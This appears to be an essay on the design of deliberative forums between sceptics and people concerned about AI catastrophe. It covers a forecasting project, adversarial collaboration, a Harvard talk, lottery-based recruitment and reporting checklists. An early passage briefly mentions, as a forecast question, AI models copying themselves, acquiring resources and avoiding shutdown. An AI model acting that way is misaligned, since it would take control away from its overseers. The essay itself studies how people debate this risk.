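The best question for bringing opponents together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR is an organisation that tests whether advanced AI models could be dangerous. Rosenberg and colleagues worked out the question's effect on every possible pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant. In the median pair, the sceptic (alias "Blake") put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and the concerned participant (alias "Yael") put it at 22.9%.

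If the testers found these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, so the gap between them would grow from 22.7 points to about 30.3. If the testers didn't find them, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19.2. Combining the two participants' own forecasts gives a 22% chance that the testers would find the abilities. The gap they should expect after 2030 is therefore

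0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

That is roughly 5% smaller than their original disagreement. The two would get closer only if the testers found nothing, because Yael would then worry less. A few sceptics said a positive finding would alarm them greatly. "Kim", for example, would raise their estimate from 0.02% to 5%, but gave the finding only a 0.1% chance.

Another question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, one of them Nate Soares, would by 2030 halve their own estimates of the risk of catastrophe. If they did, "Riley", one of the concerned, would drop from 30% to 15%, while "Claire", a sceptic, wouldn't change her forecast. Each group expected to learn a lot if its own respected peers changed their minds and very little if the other group's did. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating their peers' changes of mind as a sign of what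 evidence had turned up. That is sensible, but it also means the two groups can see the same event and respond to different people.

The most surprising agreement came from a survey that a participant had suggested. It covered a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being caused by AI. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one would happen, and the median sceptic gave 30%. Both groups also expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed mainly about timing. The concerned expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Nobody had asked these questions at the start, so it is unclear whether the groups had moved closer on them or had agreed all along.

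### Which opponents were in the room

The Institute recruited its eleven sceptics from the 2022 tournament. It chose people who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had stood out for reasoning well and being collaborative. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

These criteria could have distorted the result in opposite directions. Collaborative people are probably easier to persuade than the average sceptic, which would make a forum look more effective than it is. But these sceptics had also spent several months in a tournament that rewarded people for sharing persuasive arguments. If the Institute used their forecasts from the end of it, anyone the experts had persuaded to go above 1% was excluded, and the second project tested further debate on people who had already resisted it. The effect may have been small, since the tournament persuaded few people,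 but it would make the sceptics less typical than they appear.

The Institute began recruiting the concerned participants by asking staff at Open Philanthropy for recommendations. It then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew about AI, such as people from the research organisations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. It wanted people who were likely to put the risk above 10% and could explain their views clearly. Open Philanthropy's staff recommended or approved the domain experts in this group.

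Asking the funder made sense because critics of the tournament had complained that nobody in it could make a compelling case for AI risk, and a large funder of AI safety work knows who can. But people whom the same funder's staff recommend or approve are likely to have more in common than their forecasts. They may have read the same essays, worked together and settled on the same few arguments. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe for unusual reasons, or who dislikes Open Philanthropy, would have been less likely to be chosen. The sceptics might have found such a person more persuasive or much less so.

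The project may not have brought opposing coalitions together. The Institute chose participants by their estimates of the chance of extinction, which are a poor guide to what they want governments to do. Many of the sceptics described themselves as concerned about advanced AI. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Anyone who believes that counts as concerned in this report, which defines the term by whether a person thinks catastrophe is a serious enough possibility to shape policy now. The project's sceptics and concerned participants disagreed much more in their forecasts than some of them did in their policy core beliefs.

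The organisers did not specifically recruit AI ethics scholars, accelerationists or industry sceptics. The participants were anonymous, so one or two could have been present, perhaps among the domain experts. But the main question was about the probability of existential catastrophe, so participants had little reason to raise arguments that would not change that forecast. For example, an ethics scholar might say that forecasting extinction in 2100 was a waste of money. An accelerationist might agree with the sceptics' 0.1% and want to discuss the patients who would die if AI research slowed down.

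Superforecasters also aren't a coalition in Weible and Nohrstedt's sense, because they don't coordinate to influence AI policy. They are more like well-informed jurors. Recruiting them was a reasonable way to test whether the arguments for AI risk persuade people with good forecasting records, but it doesn't show how rival campaigners would behave.

### What the lack of convergence shows

Rosenberg and colleagues list many limitations, most of which concern forecasting. Nobody has shown that people can predict technological change many decades ahead. Participants also struggled with conditional forecasts, and the organisers dropped 13 inconsistent or implausible sets of answers, about 2% of the total. The concerned participants' answers to one question, about AI systems killing large numbers of people, changed substantially when they spent an hour on it instead of ten minutes. Several of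 them had said that new policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but lowered those forecasts when policymakers began to pay attention.

The limitations section of Rosenberg and colleagues' report doesn't mention recruitment, which is a serious omission because the main conclusion depends on it. They conclude that disagreement about AI risk isn't due to a lack of engagement, poor-quality participants or the groups misunderstanding each other. They call the evidence for this "moderate" in the body of the report and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems right for the 22 people who took part, but may overstate the evidence about the wider public debate.

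The best evidence suggests that the two sides could explain each other's positions. Both groups, for example, listed the difficulty of killing every human as one of the sceptics' main arguments. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the first argument listed for the concerned group, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Still, most participants in each group said they were satisfied with the other group, and it seems unlikely that a simple misunderstanding survived 80 hours of work.

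Another reader suggested that people predicting something unprecedented need a longer argument than people who expect the future to resemble the past, so their reliance on theory may reflect their position and not their temperament. A commenter who thought this was probably right still saw the failure to move the superforecasters as a bad sign for the arguments. He pointed out that the concerned group had more at stake in changing their minds. If safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by deciding that the risk is 2% or 3% after all. This would make the concerned group more biased. But their forecasts fell, which one wouldn't expect if they couldn't accept being wrong, though they mostly attributed the change to the news and not to their opponents.

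Eleven sceptics are also too few to rule out much. None ended the project above 2%. Suppose, generously, that they were a random sample of all such sceptics, and that eight weeks of debate could persuade 24% of the whole group to go above 2%. A random sample of eleven would still include no persuadable sceptics about 5% of the time (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). The result makes it unlikely that most sceptics of this kind are easy to persuade, but one in five could be. Sabatier's framework would not have predicted much movement on a question like this.

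The project gives organisers a reason to doubt the common hope that opponents disagree about AI because they have never had a proper conversation. These opponents had a long, moderated conversation, were paid for it, and knew what would count as evidence. The project is much weaker evidence on whether rival coalitions can learn from each other about a narrower policy, such as how to test AI models, because nobody measured that. Larsen's study of Danish pharmacy policy, where coalitions learned from each other even on fundamentals, is still a reason to think they might.

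### Scientists who tested their disagreements together

Adversarial collaboration is older than the debate over AI risk, and researchers have mostly used it for disputes that an experiment could help to settle. Typically, two teams with conflicting results on a subject such as memory or loss aversion design a new study together. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. When asked whether either side had shifted its beliefs by the end, about 34% of the scholars reported updating, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated.

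The scholars were asked whether either side had moved, so the third who reported a change weren't necessarily admitting that they had been wrong. They said that both sides had moved about equally or that their opponent had moved towards them. Five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough, and no scholar said that the results favoured the opponent. More often, the scholars came away with a better idea of when each theory holds, and one described people as opening their minds "a little wider" rather than changing them much.

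Even this modest result probably overstates how well the method works. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people from 18 projects. They had identified one failed project, but everyone who replied had finished a collaboration or nearly finished one. Scholars who suspect that their theory would fail a fair test may also avoid these projects. Tetlock, who has long promoted the method, worked on both of the Forecasting Research Institute's projects.

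The scholars most often advised choosing an adversary carefully and looking for someone humble, curious and respectful. The Institute did much the same when it recruited collaborative sceptics. This is good advice for finishing a joint project, and 27 of the 29 scholars said they would do another, though nine of them only in particular circumstances. But organisers who select pleasant opponents learn less about how a typical opponent would react.

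Scientists who disagree can also run an experiment, which people arguing about AI extinction cannot do. One scholar reported that his team changed its mind after finding that one of its own analytical decisions had partly caused the contradiction between the two sides. The 22 participants in the Institute's project could only agree on questions to look at in 2030, so they had to stop arguing before most of the evidence came in.

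### A talk that changed minds, and a panel

An audience's views on AI risk changed more in about an hour at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 than the sceptics' had in two months. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected the counterarguments from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One was that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

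About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the average, calculated from range midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

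Kestin and Soares calculate a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for this shift. The ratio compares two explanations of the 35 changes, one in which each person had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up, a figure taken from the same data, and one in which each was equally likely to move up or down. It is good evidence that more people moved up than chance would explain, but it doesn't show why they moved, whether the change lasted beyond that evening, or how people who stayed at home would have reacted.

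The effect depended heavily on how much people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Yet people at every level of familiarity had started with similar estimates of the risk. Newcomers were hearing most of the arguments for the first time, while experts had probably heard them often, so we would expect this pattern if the arguments themselves were partly responsible for the changes. This also helps explain why the Institute's participants hardly changed their estimates, since many of them had spent months on the question before the project began.

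The Harvard audience, however, consisted largely of people who already took the risk seriously, not opponents. The organisers advertised the talk mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to subscribers of the Harvard Book Store's mailing list, and attendees chose to come to an evening about a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In other polls with the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. The audience's median estimate of the risk was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave AI Impacts in 2023, though the added assumption that companies would be unimpeded may have raised the audience's figure.

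Still, 43% of respondents began with an estimate below 40%, which left some room for disagreement. Kestin and Soares found that starting estimates did not significantly predict who moved. They don't say how many respondents began below 5%, where most of the Institute's sceptics would have been, so the survey can't show whether the talk would persuade a real sceptic.

Forty people completed only the survey before the talk. If none of them changed their views, the share who became more worried would fall from 33% to 22%. Some respondents may also have felt that they ought to report more worry after listening to Soares, even in an anonymous poll. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. He and Kestin acknowledge the self-selection, the missing answers and the social pressure. They describe their result as evidence that a public event can shift people's views, particularly those of newcomers.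 That is a fair description, but the result is not evidence about opponents.

At the Berkman Klein Center's AI Triad, held at Harvard four months earlier, Crawford, Kak and McGrail came from three different camps, so the audience could hear opponents answer one another directly instead of hearing a moderator pass on objections. But the Center seems to have published no survey of the speakers or the audience, so we can't tell whether any of them learned anything. Such a survey can be short, since Kestin and Soares needed only four questions beforehand, five afterwards and a QR code.

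## Recruiting across coalitions and reporting who took part

The Forecasting Research Institute chose both sides of its debate itself. Organisers who want the opposing camp to accept the people chosen to represent it have to give up some of that control before sending invitations.

### Before the invitations go out

One way to give up control is to organise the forum jointly. If an AI safety group and an ethics institute run it together, each can invite people the other doesn't know. An ethics scholar also has less reason to distrust an invitation from a colleague.

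According to *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*, the governance committee of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate included people from think tanks, unions, businesses and universities, and citizens took turns filling two of the seats. Three guarantors checked the process for impartiality and reported after every session. But the prime minister nominated the committee's two co-chairs, who then appointed 13 other members, so the committee's breadth depended largely on two people. Similarly, a safety group that picks its own ethics partner will probably pick the friendliest one. It could ask several ethics organisations to choose the partner instead.

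The partners can then write the agenda together, and each can strike out questions that presuppose the other's position. In a mixed forum, "Which AI risks need new laws in the next two years, if any?" is a better question than "How should governments stop AI from causing extinction?" because everyone can answer it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) recommends defining problems jointly, for example by specifying where safety and ethics risks interact. This can take weeks, and the partners may settle on a question so bland that nobody needs to disagree about it. The paper also recommends debates and adversarial workshops, which make that outcome less likely.

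Colorado's water roundtables, which Koebele studied, let outside bodies fill many of the seats. Counties, municipalities and water districts appointed ten members of each roundtable. State law required another ten to include people representing environmental, farming, recreational, industrial and household water interests. An AI forum could ask three organisations in each camp for names and accept whomever they name, unless the person has a record of abuse or of breaking confidences. Critics would then find it hard to accuse the organisers of choosing mild opponents.

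This is harder in AI because no organisation speaks for all accelerationists or all ethics scholars, so the organisers still decide which three to ask. Delegates can also be more rigid than the people they represent, as Alvaro Bedoya said of the trade associations in the facial recognition talks.

Asking invitees to suggest more names is easier, but it may not change much. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop whose multidisciplinary steering committee helped compile a list of 88 people. A nomination form, meant to reduce reliance on established networks, added only 12. Organisers can also recruit at events that both sides attend. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recruited most of its participants through the conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, which has a larger technical safety community than the specialist ethics conferences.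 Its 93 survey respondents included 32 technical and 26 sociotechnical researchers. That is a good mix of fields, but accelerationists and investors are less likely to attend such a conference.

### Making it worth an opponent's time

Payment mostly lowers the cost of attending, which can determine whether a campaign group with two employees takes part. The open-source workshop covered travel for about a third of its participants, while The Curve offers travel support only "in rare cases".

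Payment does little to persuade people who object to lending a forum legitimacy. Most of the opponents invited to the Finnish experiment stayed away despite the gift certificate. An investor doesn't need a fee, and an ethics scholar may be less inclined to accept if the fee comes from a funder she distrusts. Taking money from several camps helps with her objection but requires more fundraising.

If participants have a right to publish dissent, taking part lends less legitimacy to conclusions they reject. The organisers could promise every participant 300 unedited words in the same document as the joint statement, and the right to remove their name at any time before publication. They should put this in writing before anyone accepts. Scholars whom Isch and colleagues surveyed gave similar advice about joint research with opponents, recommending agreements that serve "almost as a contract".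 Dissents cost almost nothing to print, but they make for a weaker headline, and journalists may quote only the main text.

A link to a real decision matters most to people who are happy with things as they are. In Colorado, the governor ordered a state water plan based largely on the roundtables' work, and the state gave each roundtable money to spend on goals its members agreed on. One participant told Koebele that this shared funding had surely saved the process. In France, the president promised to follow up on the citizens' proposals "without filter", and six legal experts helped turn them into legal text.

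A private organiser can't offer participants influence over a law, but she could ask a minister or an AI company to answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date. The drawback of raising the stakes is that delegates who might influence a law will stick more closely to their instructions, and lobbyists will want their seats.

Some leading opponents will refuse to take part whatever the organisers offer. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting people who have worked with these opponents but are less committed to their position. If a well-known investor declines, for example, an analyst at his firm might accept. She could explain his arguments well, but changing her mind would influence his coalition less than changing his.

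### Choosing people by lot

Organisers of citizens' assemblies also have to deal with refusals, since typically only 2% to 5% of the people they invite accept. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure, a form of stratified random selection. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, then draw a panel at random from those who are willing, subject to quotas. For example, a panel of 40 might have to include between 19 and 21 women and meet similar limits for age and education.

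Quotas can leave some volunteers with almost no chance of a seat. Older software filled a panel one person at a time, checking only that each choice left the quotas achievable. In one assembly, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance was 6.4%, but at least one volunteer had a chance of no more than 0.03%.

Flanigan and colleagues' method, LEXIMIN, chooses a whole panel at once:

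1. A computer builds a collection of panels that all meet the quotas.
2. It gives each panel a probability, chosen so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of a seat has as high a chance as possible.
3. It does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on.
4. It draws one panel using those probabilities.

This raised the lowest chance in the same assembly to 2.6%. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers converted the result into 1,000 numbered panels and drew the winning number live with lottery machines, so volunteers could check their own chances.

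The method would suit a forum that claims to represent AI researchers, who number in the tens of thousands, but it is much less suitable for representing coalitions. Suppose 60 people volunteer for 40 seats, of whom 40 are concerned about catastrophe, 12 are ethics scholars and 8 are accelerationists or industry sceptics. To get as close as possible to equal camps, the organisers would have to seat all 20 people from the other camps and draw lots only among the concerned, so the lottery would make no difference to the camps that are hardest to recruit.

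Climate Assembly UK had the same difficulty. Its organisers wrote to 30,000 households and got 1,715 volunteers for 110 seats. People who were "not at all concerned" about climate change were entitled to six or seven seats, but only four had volunteered. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), who used the assembly's data in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, write that the organisers should have invited far more people. An AI forum that tried this would soon run out of people to invite if there are only a few hundred prominent accelerationists.

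Principled refusals are an even bigger problem. The 2020 method favours volunteers from groups that rarely accept. A volunteer who had a 2% chance of accepting is five times as likely to be drawn from the pool as one who had a 10% chance. This works only if everyone has some chance of accepting. An ethics scholar who would never attend a meeting about extinction has none, so no weighting can bring her in. The method also estimates people's chances from traits such as age and education, which wouldn't show who objects on principle.

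Lotteries are more useful for choosing among people a camp has already nominated. If ethics organisations nominate 30 willing people and the forum's organisers draw 13 at random, the organisers can't pick the 13 most agreeable.

### Surveying the people who stay away

Organisers can learn how people who decline differ from those who accept by surveying everyone before the forum. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people whether they would join a survey panel that combines humans with AI. Those likely to join had an average score of 3.63 for their attitude to AI, compared with 3.13 for those unlikely to join, so a survey of only the willing would have made the public look keener on AI than it was. However, respondents only said what they would do, and people who actually refuse an invitation may ignore the survey too.

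It helps to send the survey before the invitation, under a neutral heading. The emails for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) described the survey to researchers only as related to AI, which made it harder for them to choose whether to answer based on its specific topic. But only 6.2% of recipients took part. Forum organisers contact far fewer people, so they can send personal reminders and pay respondents. If some people still don't reply, organisers can use their public statements instead.

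The organisers should repeat the survey about six months after the forum, since opinions can drift back once people return to their colleagues. They should send it to everyone they approached, because a follow-up only for volunteers adds another round of self-selection. *Studying People to Study AI* notes that respondents who volunteered for a follow-up interview were probably already engaged with its subject.

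When more people apply than there are seats, organisers can assign places by lot. The applicants who miss out form a control group, because they wanted to come just as much as those who got in. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* discusses lotteries that applicants must meet a threshold to enter. For an AI forum, the threshold could be relevant knowledge and a promise to follow the rules. Some well-qualified applicants will resent having the same chance as people who barely passed, and funders may be unhappy if a famous applicant loses. The organisers can reserve a few places for speakers and leave them out of the analysis. Promising unsuccessful applicants a place the following year should make them more willing to answer the surveys.

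### A design for forty seats

Suppose the organisers recruit 80 willing people, of whom 28 are concerned, 26 are ethics scholars and 26 are accelerationists or industry sceptics. They draw lots within each camp to fill 40 seats, so 14, 13 and 13 people attend. All 80 answer the same questions before the forum and six months after it. Some questions should be about the chance of catastrophe, and others about secondary beliefs, which are more likely to change.

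Recruitment would be the hardest part. Finding 26 willing accelerationists or industry sceptics would take 325 invitations at the 8% acceptance rate in history A. If joint organising, payment and a right to dissent raised the rate to 40%, it would take 65 invitations. Nobody has shown that these measures can raise the rate that far.

The next question is how large a change the forum could detect. Suppose answers are on a 100-point scale and individual changes over six months have a standard deviation of 10 points. With n people in each group, the smallest effect that the organisers would have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

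2.8 × 10 × √(2/n)

| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who attended and everyone who lost the draw | 40 | 6.3 points |
| The same, if 12 people in each group skip the last survey | 28 | 7.5 points |
| Ethics scholars only | 13 | 11.0 points |
| Ethics scholars only, over four forums | 52 | 5.5 points |

In Finland, opponents of immigration in mixed groups moved about 9 points further than the control group (converted to a 100-point scale). A single AI forum could probably detect an average effect of that size across all its participants, but it would often miss an effect of the same size within one camp.

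If concerned participants became less worried and everyone else became more worried, the changes would cancel out. The organisers should therefore also measure how far each person moved towards the other side. The figures in the table are a little optimistic, because people in the same room influence one another. One persuasive speaker might change the views of all 40 participants, and the organisers could mistake her effect for that of the format. Repeating the forum with different speakers would help to separate the two effects.

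Even with a lottery, the result covers only people who were willing to come.

### A short reporting form

Medical researchers already have a model for reporting this information. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) gives a 35-item checklist for consensus exercises in health research, including who chose the panellists and by what criteria, how many invitations went out, what incentives people had, how many answered each round, and what the funders did. Gattrell and colleagues report their own process the same way. They invited 133 people, 72 agreed to take part, and 51 completed the last of three rounds.

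Complete reports are still rare. In their companion guide, *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024) had to include some examples that only partly satisfied a checklist item. The checklist also has no item on which side of a dispute the panellists were on, which is what a reader of an AI consensus statement most needs to know.

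A shorter form would be enough for an AI forum. Here it is for the invented forum of 40, using the invitations from history A and made-up details for the rest.

| | Concerned | AI ethics scholars | Accelerationists or industry sceptics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approached | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Accepted | 34 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| Attended to the end | 34 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| Signed | 31 | 1 | 0 | 32 |

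| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who chose the invitees? | Three organisers, all concerned about catastrophe |
| What were the criteria? | Published work on AI or a senior job in AI policy; no required belief |
| Why did 60 people not accept? | No reply, 31; no time, 14; objected to the subject or to a joint statement, 10; other reasons, 5 |
| Who paid? | One foundation that funds AI safety research; it commented on the guest list |
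| Who coded the camps? | Two researchers from outside the team, using statements made before the invitations; they agreed on 91 of 100 people (Cohen's kappa 0.86) |

This form shows that 31 of the 32 signatures came from one camp, and that the organisers tried to recruit others. If history B had produced the same forum, the "approached" row would read 40, 5 and 3, and readers would have more reason to question whom the organisers invited.

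A forum's report should say who its funders were and what they did. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* does this well, disclosing that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but did not influence how the data were collected or interpreted.

Most of the form is quick to fill in if the organisers keep records as they go. Coding takes the most time. If two coders each spend half an hour on each person, coding 100 people will take 100 hours in total.

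### What breadth and openness cost

A broad forum can stall technical work. Koebele notes that collaboration between people with very different beliefs can require lengthy deliberation and may produce only "lowest common denominator" solutions. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* also accepts that bridging divides may not always be feasible or desirable. Engineers designing a way to verify limits on AI training will make slow progress if a third of the participants reject the limits. Organisers can avoid this by giving the design to a small technical group and asking a broader forum whether anyone should use it.

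Some opponents may attend in bad faith, to waste time or collect material for a hostile article. A consensus rule lets any one of them block everything. Publishing a majority text with dissents removes that veto, but also the protection that Sabatier wanted for honest minorities. A majority text is probably still better for a short forum, where participants have had no time to build trust.

A neutral chair can also help. Arbiters told Isch and colleagues that they had paused heated meetings and sometimes negotiated with each side in separate email threads. Organisers should write the rules of conduct in advance and apply them to their friends as well, because people are tempted to treat a difficult opponent as a dishonest one.

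Participants may also suffer for what they say, especially if they work for an AI company. The Delphi study on AI risks collected answers anonymously and reported only totals. Its experts could appear as co-authors or in the acknowledgements, or stay anonymous. A forum can offer similar choices, but if it publishes names alongside the form, anyone who knows the field could work out which two guests the coders had called accelerationists or industry sceptics. Those guests may dislike the label, so organisers should let people see and challenge how they were coded.

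Publishing refusals could breach the confidence of people who declined privately. Organisers should therefore publish totals, combine very small categories and never give names without permission. Even a vague reason for refusing, such as "one company's lawyers objected", can identify someone if only three companies were invited. A university or another outside body could keep the full list and confirm that the published totals are correct. With these precautions, confidentiality is a poor reason to withhold the number of people invited.

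### When one coalition is enough

A forum drawn from one coalition suits tasks that start from the members' shared belief, such as designing ways to verify red lines. It also makes sense when the coalition is drafting its own position or when participants could not speak safely in front of opponents.

Such a forum should say who took part. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which surveyed 67 people about the prospect of computers with subjective experience, states that its sample probably overrepresents those who find the idea plausible or important. An AI forum could say something similar in the first paragraph of its statement: "Most of us already believed that AI could cause a catastrophe. We discussed how to reduce that risk, not whether it exists." The statement's title should also refer to "scientists concerned about catastrophic risk" rather than just "experts". These disclosures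 would not make a verification method less useful to a government, because the method's value depends on whether it works.
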